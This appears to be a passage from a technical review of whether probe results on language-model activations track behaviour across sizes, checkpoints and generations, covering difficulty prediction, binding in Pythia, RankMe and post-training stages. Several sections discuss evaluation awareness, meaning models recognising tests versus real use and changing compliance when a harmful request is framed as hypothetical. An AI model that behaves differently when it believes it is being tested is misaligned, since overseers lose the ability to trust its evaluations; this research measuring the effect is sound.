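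Scores can also differ between teams, which adds to the uncertainty from sampling error. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of probe on a subset of the same SAD prompts. Their scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models, 0.860 and 0.696, are close to Manek's. But for Gemma 2 they found a rise from 2B to 9B where Manek found a fall, in both the base models (0.675 to 0.755) and the instruction-tuned ones (0.687 to 0.707). Their scores for instruction-tuned Gemma 3 also rise with size, from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B. Gemma 3 supplied half the models that Chaudhary and colleagues name in their fit. A researcher who used Gemma 3 would therefore tend to find that scores rise with size, while one who used Llama 3.2 would find that they fall.

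Manek's more striking result is that the best layer changes with model size. In Qwen 2.5, it is near the end of the network at 1.5B and 3B, and near the start at 14B and 32B. In Gemma 2 27B, it is also earlier than in the smaller Gemma 2 models. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt.

The 14B model's result seems to have a simpler explanation, which is that the probe is responding to vocabulary. The model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is the first layer, and Manek reads activations before the layer's attention step. If the layer numbers are as Manek describes them, no information has passed between tokens at that point, so each activation depends only on its own token. Averaging the probe's score over the prompt is then equivalent to a weighted word count, and the AUROC of 0.754 means that vocabulary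 alone separates SAD's two kinds of prompt fairly well.

Manek also checked in two ways whether the models had memorised SAD. First, Manek gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 questions and had it write the rest. The overlap with the missing text scored only 0.11 to 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect copy. Second, Manek compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict a text, on SAD's test-or-use prompts and on other SAD items. Memorised prompts should have lower perplexity, but all 11 models had 1.2 to 6.3 times higher perplexity on the test-or-use prompts.

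The continuation check is good evidence against verbatim memorisation, but the perplexity check is weaker. The comparison items come from the same dataset, SAD, and share some of its text, so a model trained on all of it could pass. The ratio also falls from 2.05 in the smallest Qwen model to 1.18 in the largest. This could be because larger models are more familiar with the prompts or because they are better at prediction in general.

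### Do models with better probes recognise tests more often?

Manek doesn't calculate the correlation between probe scores and accuracy, but the table includes the data needed to do so. The rank correlation is −0.6 across the six Qwen models, +1 across the three Gemma models and −0.26 across all 11. The exact test described earlier gives p-values of 0.24 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemma, and the pooled correlation is no closer to significance. These data are compatible with no relationship, and also with a fairly strong one in either direction.

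The behavioural measure is also limited, because a model that answers "evaluation" to every prompt scores exactly 50%, even if it would rank the prompts well when asked for a probability. The low accuracy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B, which have the best probe scores in their family, could come from a preference for one of the two words. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts, so its 50.8% accuracy is based on about 240 prompts.

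Nayan and colleagues tested many more models, 37 in all, and used a behavioural measure that avoids this problem. They had each model judge 500 chat transcripts and calculated an AUROC from its judgements. The best model, Qwen3 14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Across the models with both measures, the rank correlation between probe scores and these judgements was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. With more than 30 models, a strong positive relationship would probably have been visible, even allowing for the fact that some belong to the same family.

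A correlation this weak can also result from poor measurements. Nayan and colleagues scored ten Gemma models on a second set of prompts, designed so that format no longer reveals purpose. The rank correlation between the two sets of probe scores, calculated from their tables, is only 0.39. If both sets were meant to measure the same property, this unreliability would limit the expected correlation with any behaviour to about $\sqrt{0.39}$, or 0.63.

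The type of probe matters even more. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.707 on SAD, while logistic regression trained on SAD prompts scored 0.996. The activations therefore contain almost all the information needed to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, though that information may only reflect their wording. The lower scores that researchers compare across models measure how well a direction learnt from one small synthetic dataset transfers to SAD, which can vary between models whose activations contain equally good information.

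Nayan and colleagues also report that representation and behaviour diverge within this one Gemma model. When they rewrote the SAD prompts in several ways, the model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the logistic probe stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the rewriting destroys the model's answer but leaves the representation intact. However, the rewrites that lowered accuracy most began by stating that the AI was "undergoing testing", and the fall came from ordinary prompts that the model now labelled as tests. "Test" is a reasonable answer to a prompt that contains this statement, so the behaviour changed because the rewrites had changed the question.

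Nayan and colleagues calculated 15 correlations between their measures. Only one was significant, and it was between two behaviours. Models that were better at judging transcripts changed their compliance less when a harmful request was framed differently, such as with a claim that the situation was hypothetical (−0.79, or −0.77 after allowing for model size). No probe score predicted either behaviour.

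### Hard for people or hard for the model?

Problem difficulty allows a cleaner comparison, because the relevant behaviour, solving the problem, is easy to score. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) assigns difficulty scores to problems from several sources. The scores are based on human results for the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the programming site Codeforces, and on the results of thousands of language models for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

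In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict these difficulty scores before the model had written anything. The best rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty were 0.88 for AMC, 0.81 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K. They conclude that models encode difficulty for people better than difficulty for language models. But the three sets contain different problems, so the type of problem could also explain the gap.

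They also report that the probes improve with size, fitting $1-\rho=C\,N^{-\alpha}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $N$ the number of weights. For AMC, $\alpha$ is 0.045, so a model ten times as large closes only about 10% of the gap to a perfect correlation. Size explains 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap. The AMC correlations all lie between 0.82 and 0.88, for models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights. Models across this range differ far more in their ability to solve competition problems, so the strength of this representation can account for little of the difference in behaviour.

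In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used AMC problems for both kinds of difficulty, which removed the confound of using different datasets. They measured each model's success rate on every problem over repeated attempts (50 for the small models, 5 for GPT-OSS-20B). The table gives rank correlations on new problems. The word baseline uses only the words in the problem. GPT-OSS-20B appears at three reasoning-length settings.

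| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words | Own success: probe | Own success: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is easier to decode than a model's own success in every row of the table, so the original finding doesn't depend on comparing different problems. Much of human difficulty can also be predicted from the wording of the problems alone. Probes trained on a model's own success capture information that the human difficulty scores don't, since they predict GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than those scores do.

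The three GPT-OSS rows are especially useful because the weights are identical. With longer reasoning, the model succeeds more often, but the probe predicts its success less well. On a separate group of mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that extended reasoning makes the signal harder to read with a linear probe.

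The fall in AUROC could also come from success rates bunching together near 100% as the model solves more problems, which makes the remaining differences harder to predict from any source. The word baseline falls too, and the probe's lead over it stays between 0.15 and 0.19 at all three settings. The fall also rests partly on very few failures. The AUROC is an average over three tests, one of which has 30 questions, and at the high setting the model got 28 of them right. Two failures are too few for a stable AUROC on that test, which makes up a third of the average.

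GPT-OSS-20B writes longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it can solve them reliably. But the model's own success signal predicts failure better than human difficulty does, so a researcher's conclusion about human difficulty would depend on which behaviour they measured.

All these results concern which problems a given model will fail, and the probes predict that well enough to be useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each problem to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost, which matched the strongest model's accuracy on one mathematics test for about 70% less money. But the probe scores don't show which model fails more often. Qwen2.5-Math 7B solves more problems than the 1.5B version (80.9% against 72.4% on the separate tests), yet the probe for each model's own success scores 0.64 in both.

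Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found similar signals in three model families with 7 to 70 billion weights. They trained a probe on trivia questions to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be correct. The probe also worked on other sets of factual questions, where it predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did, but it did much worse on mathematics. Its score tended to be low when a model replied "I don't know" as well as when the model answered wrongly. Here too, the link between score and behaviour was found by comparing questions, and it may not hold when comparing models.

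### When accuracy jumps from one size to the next

Another researcher asked whether sudden gains in accuracy come with changes inside the model, using 37 open models from eight families and 27 subjects from MMLU. For each of the 216 combinations of family and subject, the researcher looked for an abrupt jump in accuracy between neighbouring model sizes and measured how much relevant information a probe could read at every layer.

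Probe results and accuracy changed together, most consistently where accuracy jumped strongly or only weakly, and less consistently where it rose smoothly. The agreement also differed between families. Where accuracy jumped strongly, probes could first read the information at an earlier relative depth, while the layers that carried most of it shifted deeper.

The 216 combinations amount to far fewer than 216 independent tests because they reuse the same 37 models. Each family has four or five sizes on average, so three or four steps between sizes. If the largest change in the probe results and the largest change in accuracy each fell on a random step, they would coincide a quarter to a third of the time. A link is also less surprising here than for evaluation awareness, because a probe for knowledge of a subject and an exam on that subject measure nearly the same thing, while recognising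 a test and refusing a request are much less closely related.

### A distinction that every model encodes

Models can also encode a distinction equally well but respond to it very differently. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. In one version the sender is proud and wants recognition, and in the other the sender asks for blunt criticism. Both versions end with the same sentences, and the probe reads the activations after those sentences, just before the reply begins.

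Kwon wrote each wish in eight ways and always tested the probe on wordings not used in training. A classifier based on word counts scored 48%, about chance, while the best probe scored 100% in all six models. Kwon measured behaviour as the share of 60 messages, all from senders who wanted recognition, that the model answered without offering feedback. Offers were detected with a word list, which agreed with the majority of three human raters on 88% of a sample of replies.

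| Model | Probe accuracy | Replies without unwanted feedback | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 57% | 45–68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 60% | 47–72% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100% | 65% | 53–77% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 82% | 72–92% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 88% | 80–95% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 93% | 87–98% |

Decodability doesn't determine this behaviour, since it is the same in every row. But a probe score that never varies can't correlate with anything, so the table can't show whether a stronger representation would lead to better replies. A measure that doesn't reach a ceiling, such as the amount of noise needed to break the probe, might still separate the models.

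Kwon overstates the failure by describing three of the models as discarding the sender's intent. Llama 3.1 8B offered feedback to 43% of the senders who wanted recognition and to 68% of those who asked for criticism, so its replies depend on what the sender wants, but much less than they should. Kwon acknowledges that some of the variation between models may come from a general tendency to offer feedback.

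Kwon also declines to call the pattern a scaling law. The larger Qwen2.5 models do better than the smaller ones, but a 32B version scored 78%, slightly less than the 14B one. Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini don't fit an ordering by size either. Phi-3.5-mini has the best result, with fewer than 4 billion weights.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) describes a similar gap for mythology in 18 open models with up to 32 billion weights. The models' activations group mythological motifs by culture, even in models whose answers fall back on Greek and Roman myths. The plots of these groups need some caution because they use the directions that best separate the cultures, and with 270 items in 50 dimensions, some separation will appear by chance. The layer-by-layer results are more informative. In every model, the expected answer became prominent among the predicted next tokens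 only in the last 12% of the layers, whereas the depth at which a probe worked best varied between model families.

### Successive releases

Few studies follow both a representation and a behaviour across successive releases of one lineage. Heidari and colleagues measured both in six models, but no two are different generations of the same lineage. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) includes Llama 3 and 3.1 as well as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but it takes its probe data from a single pass over each prompt, without generating an answer.

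Nayan and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B come closest to a true comparison of generations, although the models differ in size and the measures use different datasets.

| Measure (AUROC) | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on SAD, instruction-tuned | 0.707 | 0.810 |
| Probe on format-controlled prompts, instruction-tuned | 0.718 | 0.728 |
| Probe on SAD, base | 0.755 | 0.696 |
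| Probe on format-controlled prompts, base | 0.712 | 0.665 |
| Judging transcripts, instruction-tuned | 0.676 | 0.624 |

The first and last rows are weak evidence that the newer model represents tests better and recognises them less often. In the other rows, the gain in representation almost disappears when format no longer reveals the answer, and the base models changed in the opposite direction. The fall in recognition from 0.676 to 0.624 is also uncertain, since it would be about 1.5 standard errors if the 500 transcripts were evenly split.

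For difficulty, Lugoloobi and Russell list scores for each model, so Qwen2.5 can be compared with Qwen3 at similar sizes. The table shows rank correlations for the post-trained models and, in the last column, for the base models.

| Size, Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | AMC, post-trained | Codeforces, post-trained | Codeforces, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B → 1.7B | 0.851 → 0.837 | 0.612 → 0.623 | 0.572 → 0.524 |
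| 3B → 4B | 0.841 → 0.871 | 0.612 → 0.695 | 0.587 → 0.585 |
| 7B → 8B | 0.847 → 0.852 | 0.629 → 0.720 | 0.561 → 0.543 |
| 14B → 14B | 0.849 → 0.857 | 0.616 → 0.692 | 0.630 → 0.578 |
| 32B → 32B | 0.850 → 0.852 | 0.720 → 0.698 | Not listed |

The AMC scores hardly changed. On Codeforces, the three middle sizes gained 0.08 to 0.09 after post-training, while none of the four base models improved. This suggests that Qwen3's post-training, not its pretraining, made programming difficulty easier to read. With 500 problems, each gain is only about two standard errors, and the three gains aren't independent because they come from the same problems.

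Lugoloobi and Russell didn't record how many of these problems each Qwen model solves, so the comparison lacks behavioural data. Anyone can download the models and measure this, but the five pairs would still cover only one step between generations in one lineage.

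## What do checkpoints and post-training stages of one model add?

The Qwen comparison covers a single step between generations. A training run with public checkpoints provides many more points to compare, so a researcher can track both a representation and a behaviour as they develop. This comparison has far fewer confounds than one between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

One remaining confound is the learning rate. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small models with a learning rate that rose for 1,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. The rate in such a run is about half its peak at the halfway point and about 2% of its peak after 90% of the run. A late improvement could come from smaller updates letting the weights settle, as well as from the additional text.

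The number of steps is also a poor guide to how much text a model has had on any one subject. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they tested whether one linear map could turn a model's activations for any musician into its activations for the right instrument. They also counted how often pairs such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" had appeared together in OLMo's training batches up to each checkpoint. In OLMo 7B, a reliable map existed once the pairs had appeared together about 2,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training. OLMo 1B needed about 4,400. (These figures come from the paper's results. Its abstract gives about 1,000 for the 7B model, apparently by swapping it with another model.)

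Two properties can therefore appear at different steps just because the training text mentions one of them more often. Merullo and colleagues found a strong correlation with frequency, but they didn't alter the data, so they did not prove that repetition creates the map.

### Binding in Pythia

Binding means keeping track of which item belongs with which. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested it with prompts that list several pairs, followed by filler words and a question. A prompt might include "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue" and end with "The task for lock is:". The model is right if it scores "balance" above the 24 other possible answers. Each prompt uses newly drawn pairs, so a model can't have learnt the answers in advance.

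A logistic probe predicts the right word from the activations at the last token of the question. A probe that detected only which words were in the prompt, not how they were paired, could limit its guesses to those words and be right 1/K of the time with K pairs. The main tests on Pythia use six pairs, so their baseline is 1/6, or 0.167. Guessing among all 25 words would succeed only 4% of the time, which is too low a baseline.

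Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the Pythia study twice, with separate code. The second version covers every public checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B and probes the same layer throughout. Probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's own accuracy reached only 0.610. On prompts that the final model got wrong, the probe was right 95.3% of the time. The gap between probe and model grew by 0.179 for every tenfold increase in training, with an interval from 0.126 to 0.279. In Pythia 410M it grew by 0.058, with an interval from −0.051 to 0.143, which overlaps slightly with the first. Because the interval for the smaller model includes zero, the results don't show a growing gap there, but they don't rule out a modest one.

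Decodability rises faster than accuracy and ends higher, but the results don't show that it starts rising earlier, so they don't establish that the model represents the pairs before it learns to use them. Ravulapalli and Chadha had decided in advance to test for this order by checking whether the model's accuracy starts to rise later than the probe's. They detected no delay, with an estimate of about 15% more training and an interval from 21% less to 63% more. They also couldn't date the start of the probe's rise, because the probe already beat the baseline at the first checkpoint. Pythia's first public checkpoint comes from before training, so if the study began there, the probe beat the baseline even on a network with random weights.

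The size of the gap also depends on the test and the layer. In the study's other tests, the final Pythia 1.4B model answered only 32% of the prompts correctly. Probes scored about 0.70 at the best layer but 0.38 at the last, much closer to the model's accuracy.

The probe also has the advantage of training on labelled examples of this task. A fairer comparison would be with a second classifier that trains on the same examples but uses only the scores the model gives to the 25 words. These scores can contain the answer even when the highest-scoring word is wrong. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the model always gives the first a score of 0 and gives the second −1 when it is correct and −2 when it isn't. The first word always scores highest, but anyone who knew the pattern could tell from the second word's score which word is correct.

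Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this comparison on 193 prompts that the final Pythia 1.4B model got wrong. The classifier that read the last layer's activations was right on 14.0% of them, and the one that read the scores was right on 18.1%. On their main measure, which also takes the classifiers' confidence into account, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. They therefore found no evidence that the model has the answer in its last layer and loses it when it calculates the scores. The test was weak, because each classifier had only 20 training examples per word and the test prompts used new wording. The low figures are still a reason to check whether the 95.3% from the other layer would hold up if the wording changed.

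The model's scores also improved in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. Among the prompts it got wrong, the right word came second in 5% of cases at step 1,000 and in 22% at the end of training.

At other sizes, probe accuracy rose during training in Pythia 1B and 6.9B but showed no clear trend in the 160M and 410M models. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out Pythia 2.8B because some of its published checkpoints contain duplicate weights, which researchers can check for before counting checkpoints. The trends have very small p-values, such as 0.0004 for seven checkpoints in perfect order, but as with any gradual process, these show only that the order wasn't random.

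They report a similar rise in OLMo 2 1B and 13B. The code that produced these results is missing from the release, so nobody outside the team can check how they chose the layer or built the prompts. The raw data and code behind their post-training results are also missing, and they had copied the original summary of those results from a log. An earlier version of the analysis is public. The team lists these gaps and says the gaps limit independent reproduction.

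### Does structure come before behaviour?

Billa trained six models with 405,000 to 151 million weights on eight tasks, such as sorting, adding and multiplying. A task counted as learnt once accuracy stayed at 50% or above for three checkpoints in a row. At the last checkpoint before a task was learnt, a probe correctly predicted the next character of the answer much more often than the model got the whole answer right. For the smallest model adding two-digit numbers, the probe was right 75% of the time and the model 43%.

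These two percentages measure different things. The sum of two two-digit numbers has two or three digits. If each digit were right 75% of the time, independently of the others, a two-digit answer would be entirely right 56% of the time and a three-digit answer 42% of the time. A model that used everything the probe detected might therefore do only slightly better than 43%.

The problem is clearer in another task, deciding whether a row of bits is odd or even. The model spells out "ODD" or "EVEN" one letter at a time, and the first letter determines the rest. If the activations come from text that includes the earlier letters of the right answer, a probe could guess the first letter and still get the others right. On average, it would get six of the two words' seven letters right, or 86%. Billa's probes scored 87% to 94%, while the models were right 42% to 49% of the time, so most of the probes'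 apparent lead may come from the earlier letters in the text.

Billa also measured the effective number of dimensions of the activations with a formula called RankMe:

$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i\Big).$$

Here $\bar\sigma_i$ is the share of the total spread that lies along direction $i$. If the activations spread equally in ten directions, RankMe is 10. In every model, RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. In all 54 combinations of hard task (addition, multiplication or modular arithmetic), model size and seed, the low point came before the model learnt the task. Billa describes this low point as a precursor of the new ability.

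The timing is much less informative than this perfect record suggests. The collapse happens early for every task, and the hard tasks are hard because the models take thousands of steps to learn them. So anything that happened around step 500 would also come before the models learned the hard tasks. Among those tasks, RankMe didn't predict which one a model would learn first.

Pythia provides a counterexample. On a test of logical deduction, Pythia 2.8B scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end. Billa puts the gap between the recovery of RankMe, near step 1,000, and the improvement in the answers at about 49,000 steps. But RankMe also collapsed and recovered in Pythia 410M, whose score on the test peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%, so it never learnt the task.

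Whether structure comes first can also depend on how the researcher measures behaviour. In Billa's small models, the probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint of its rise, on a logarithmic scale, 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. If this midpoint is taken as the moment of learning, the collapse still came first for every hard task in the smallest model, but for only 22% of them in the model with 85 million weights. Billa objects that models at the midpoint usually get 0% to 15% of the answers right and so can't yet do the task. That is a good reason to measure ability by accuracy, but researchers should also compare a gradual internal change with a gradual measure of output, because the delay may otherwise come from the 50% threshold.

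*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado, 2026) reported a probe result that a revised version of the paper later undermined. The model has an encoder, which reads a number written in base 8, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The correct answer is half the number if it is even, and three times the number plus one if it is odd. In the first version, a probe on the encoder told odd numbers from even ones with 99.7% accuracy by step 2,000, when the model got 38% of the answers right. The model's accuracy didn't jump until about step 44,000. Gomezjurado concluded that the encoder had learnt the necessary structure early and that the decoder was slow to use it.

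In base 8, however, the last digit alone shows whether a number is odd. The revised version compares the trained encoder with an untrained one and with the input digits.

| What the probe reads | Remainder after division by 16 | Leading digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input digits | 100% | 60.7% |
| Untrained encoder | 100% | 85.2% |
| Encoder at step 2,000 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Encoder at step 160,000 | 100% | 99.5% |

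Training did not improve the probe's score for the remainder, which also determines whether the number is odd. The probe's score for the leading digit of the answer did rise, and it kept rising long after the model had learnt the task.

Gomezjurado also tested how useful the encoder was at different points in training by freezing it at six checkpoints and training a new decoder on each for 1,000 steps. The new decoder reached 30% accuracy with the encoder from step 2,000, 60% with the one from step 50,000 and 93% with the one from step 200,000. The experiment used only one seed, but the differences are large. The encoder was evidently far from finished when the probe for odd numbers reached its ceiling.

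The delay before accuracy rises also depends heavily on the amount of data. The model needed 30,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy when the training set had 2,000 different numbers, but only 4,000 steps when it had 5,000. Such delays may be much shorter in large language models, which usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. Howe (2026) reports in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* that giving a one-layer model structure suited to modular addition affects how long it takes to generalise, but modular addition is also a toy task.

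### Reading other checkpoints with a fixed probe

A probe kept fixed throughout a training run gives a different picture of the model's development from one refitted at every checkpoint. Sawmya and colleagues learnt a dictionary of features from the final checkpoint of Pythia 12B and applied it to 24 earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of the features were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points by step 40,000.

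Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its features during the dip, or that training became less effective for a while. The dip could also be peculiar to the checkpoint at step 30,000, which they could test by analysing neighbouring checkpoints. As in their comparison of model sizes, an inactive feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. PolyPythias refitted its probes and found that scores had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, though it tested simpler properties in much smaller models. Sawmya and colleagues didn't measure behaviour, so their curve can't show whether the model's answers about chemistry improved when the chemistry features appeared.

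Liu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Olmo 3 7B would solve a problem, and probes trained on one checkpoint still worked on later ones. Their best design is a small neural network that uses all 32 layers. Trained at step 200,000, it scored an AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last checkpoint of the run. On Apertus-8B, a probe from step 400,000 scored 0.781 there and 0.743 at the end. A plain linear probe averaged only 0.58 on Olmo 3, about the same as a prediction from the model's error on the text. The main benefit is speed, since the probe evaluates a base model in about 3 minutes, compared with 47 minutes for generating and marking the answers.

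The probe needs the later checkpoint's activations, so it can't forecast the ability of a model that doesn't exist yet. It could also succeed partly because questions that are hard at step 200,000 are often still hard at the end of training.

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when ability changes abruptly by adding random noise to the weights.

| Olmo 3 7B at step 800,000 | Actual average score | Predicted average score | AUROC |
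|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Some noise | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| Twice as much noise | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

With more noise, the model lost 41% of its original score, but the predicted score fell by only 12%. The AUROC hardly changed, because the probe could still rank the questions. A developer could use the predicted score as an early warning that something has gone wrong, but someone using it to compare two models would badly underestimate the difference between them.

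### Post-training stages

Ravulapalli and Chadha also applied the binding test to the four published stages of OLMo 2 7B, which share a base model. The last stage adds reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Stage | Failures in 400 prompts | Model's accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | 51.5% | 0.787 |
| After SFT | 58 | 85.5% | 0.953 |
| After DPO | 49 | 87.8% | Little change |
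| Final Instruct model | 48 | 88.0% | Little change |

Both the representation and the behaviour changed most between the base model and SFT. The model's accuracy rose by 34 percentage points and the probe's by 17. From SFT to the final model, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, about one standard error if the prompts were independent.

Each stage differs from the one before in its data, learning rate and number of steps as well as its objective, so the results don't establish that learning from example answers improves binding while preference training doesn't. SFT might have helped because its examples contained many questions with short answers, and further pretraining on the same text might have helped as much. SFT also started from a model with 194 failures, while DPO started from one with only 58, so the table can't show what DPO would have done to the base model. Isolating the effect of the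 objective would require several runs from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and amount of training, that differ only in their objective.

Even the large change at SFT has at least two possible explanations. The base model may have had trouble with binding, or it may have continued the prompt without answering the question. The rise in probe accuracy suggests that the activations changed as well as the tendency to answer. But the probe reads the last token of the question, where the answer should be more readily available if the model is about to give it.

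RL on programming problems produced a less favourable result. Over 2,400 steps of this training in a version of Olmo 3 7B, accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, a drop of about two standard errors with 300 prompts. The score of a frozen probe from the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the frozen probe's drop, but Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating the recovered half as information that moved and the rest as information that vanished.

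The paper reports two analyses of the refitted probe. One covers five checkpoints and finds no trend. In the other, the probe's score falls from 0.864 to 0.792 with a p-value of 0.012. That p-value is impossible with only five checkpoints, so this analysis must have used more. The drop of 0.072 is nearly as large as the fall in the model's accuracy. The results don't clearly support the idea that the representation survived while the behaviour got worse.

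How far post-training moves a representation depends on the property. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models from several families. The direction for truthfulness was very similar before and after post-training, and steering with the base model's direction still worked in the post-trained model. The direction for refusal changed, and the base model's version transferred poorly. Duan found that refusal probes were among those that best survived updates, but those updates were comparatively small and started from chat models that had already learnt to refuse. A researcher who wants to follow refusals from a base model to its chat version should therefore refit the probe, while a frozen probe may be enough for truthfulness.

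### Do findings from one run apply to the next generation?

Later generations differ from earlier ones in much more than the amount of training text, so a trend across the checkpoints of one training run is at best evidence about one of the changes between generations.

Extending such a trend can also fail because the probe's score has a maximum. Llama 3.1 trained on about 7.5 times as many tokens as Llama 2, or 0.88 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. If the gap between probe and behaviour grew at Pythia 1.4B's rate of 0.179 per tenfold increase, it would be 0.16 wider in Llama 3.1 than in Llama 2. But Pythia's probe ended at 0.972, so close to the maximum that any substantial improvement in the model's answers from there would narrow the gap.

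Some patterns do recur in very different models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 models on the same text in the same order, using six seeds for each of three architectures, the transformer and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. They added Pythia and a set of GPT-2 models, which brought the total to 1,418 checkpoints, and recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences.

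All the models went through the same phases. Early on, a word's predicted probability mostly tracked its overall frequency. It then tracked how often the word follows the preceding word, and later how often it follows longer sequences. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 newly trained models correlated at 0.93 or more, even between architectures. It is therefore reasonable to expect the same order of phases in a new generation, at least in pretraining.

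We can infer little about rarer behaviours from this agreement. Word frequency, short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the surrounding text explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Two models could agree almost perfectly on these and still treat tests differently, because few words in ordinary sentences relate to tests. Michaelov and colleagues also trained their 18 models for only 4,000 steps and measured only word prediction.

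The results of Merullo and colleagues suggest that how often a term has appeared in the training data is a better basis for comparison than the number of steps. They trained a regression to estimate this frequency from how well a linear map worked for the term. The regression also made fairly accurate predictions for a model from another developer with different training data. For facts of this kind, part of the relationship between data and representation therefore carries over between models. The difference between OLMo 1B and 7B shows that this relationship also depends on model size.

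Researchers can also compare post-training stages across generations. In the Codeforces results for Qwen, post-training improved the probe's performance more in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5, but the larger gain could come from the data, the objective or the amount of post-training.

OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 allow a stronger test because both have public checkpoints and training data. To study evaluation awareness, a researcher could count the documents about AI tests that each OLMo 2 checkpoint had trained on and measure how probe accuracy and refusals change with that count. She could then use this relationship to predict both measures for Olmo 3 checkpoints of similar size before running them. If the Olmo 3 checkpoints scored higher than predicted after training on the same number of these documents, the amount of relevant text would not fully explain the difference between the generations.

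## What would show that a changed representation caused changed behaviour?

If her predictions for Olmo 3 came true, the researcher would have linked documents about AI tests to both the probe's accuracy and the refusal rate. She wouldn't have shown that the changed representation caused the changed behaviour, because the documents could have raised both measures even if the representation had no effect on behaviour. A new release presents the same problem, because its training can change both the representation and the behaviour.

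Lugoloobi and Russell tracked both kinds of measure while they trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on mathematics problems with RL. As the model's accuracy on test problems rose, their probe for how difficult problems are for humans improved, and their probe for how difficult they are for language models got worse. These correlations don't show that the changes in representation caused the gain in accuracy. A simpler explanation is that RL changed all three.

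A simple equation for the invented case shows what the researcher would have to find out. Suppose the refusal rate in tests is $c + b\,r$, where $r$ is the strength of the model's representation of tests, $b$ is how strongly the model responds to it, and $c$ is the model's general tendency to refuse. Between generations, $r$ rises from 1 to 2. Each row below gives refusal rates of 40% for the earlier generation and 60% for the later one.

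| What else changed | Older model | Newer model | Newer model with $r$ set back to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 + 20 × 1 = 40% | 20 + 20 × 2 = 60% | 40% |
| The response to the representation, $b$ | 30 + 10 × 1 = 40% | 30 + 15 × 2 = 60% | 45% |
| General caution, $c$, in models that ignore $r$ | 40 + 0 × 1 = 40% | 60 + 0 × 2 = 60% | 60% |

Only the last column distinguishes the explanations, and filling it in requires changing the representation inside the newer model. If $b$ also changed, the measured effect depends on which model the researcher intervenes on. Weakening the representation in the newer model removes 15 of the 20 points, but strengthening it in the older model would have added only 10.

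### Why decodability is not use

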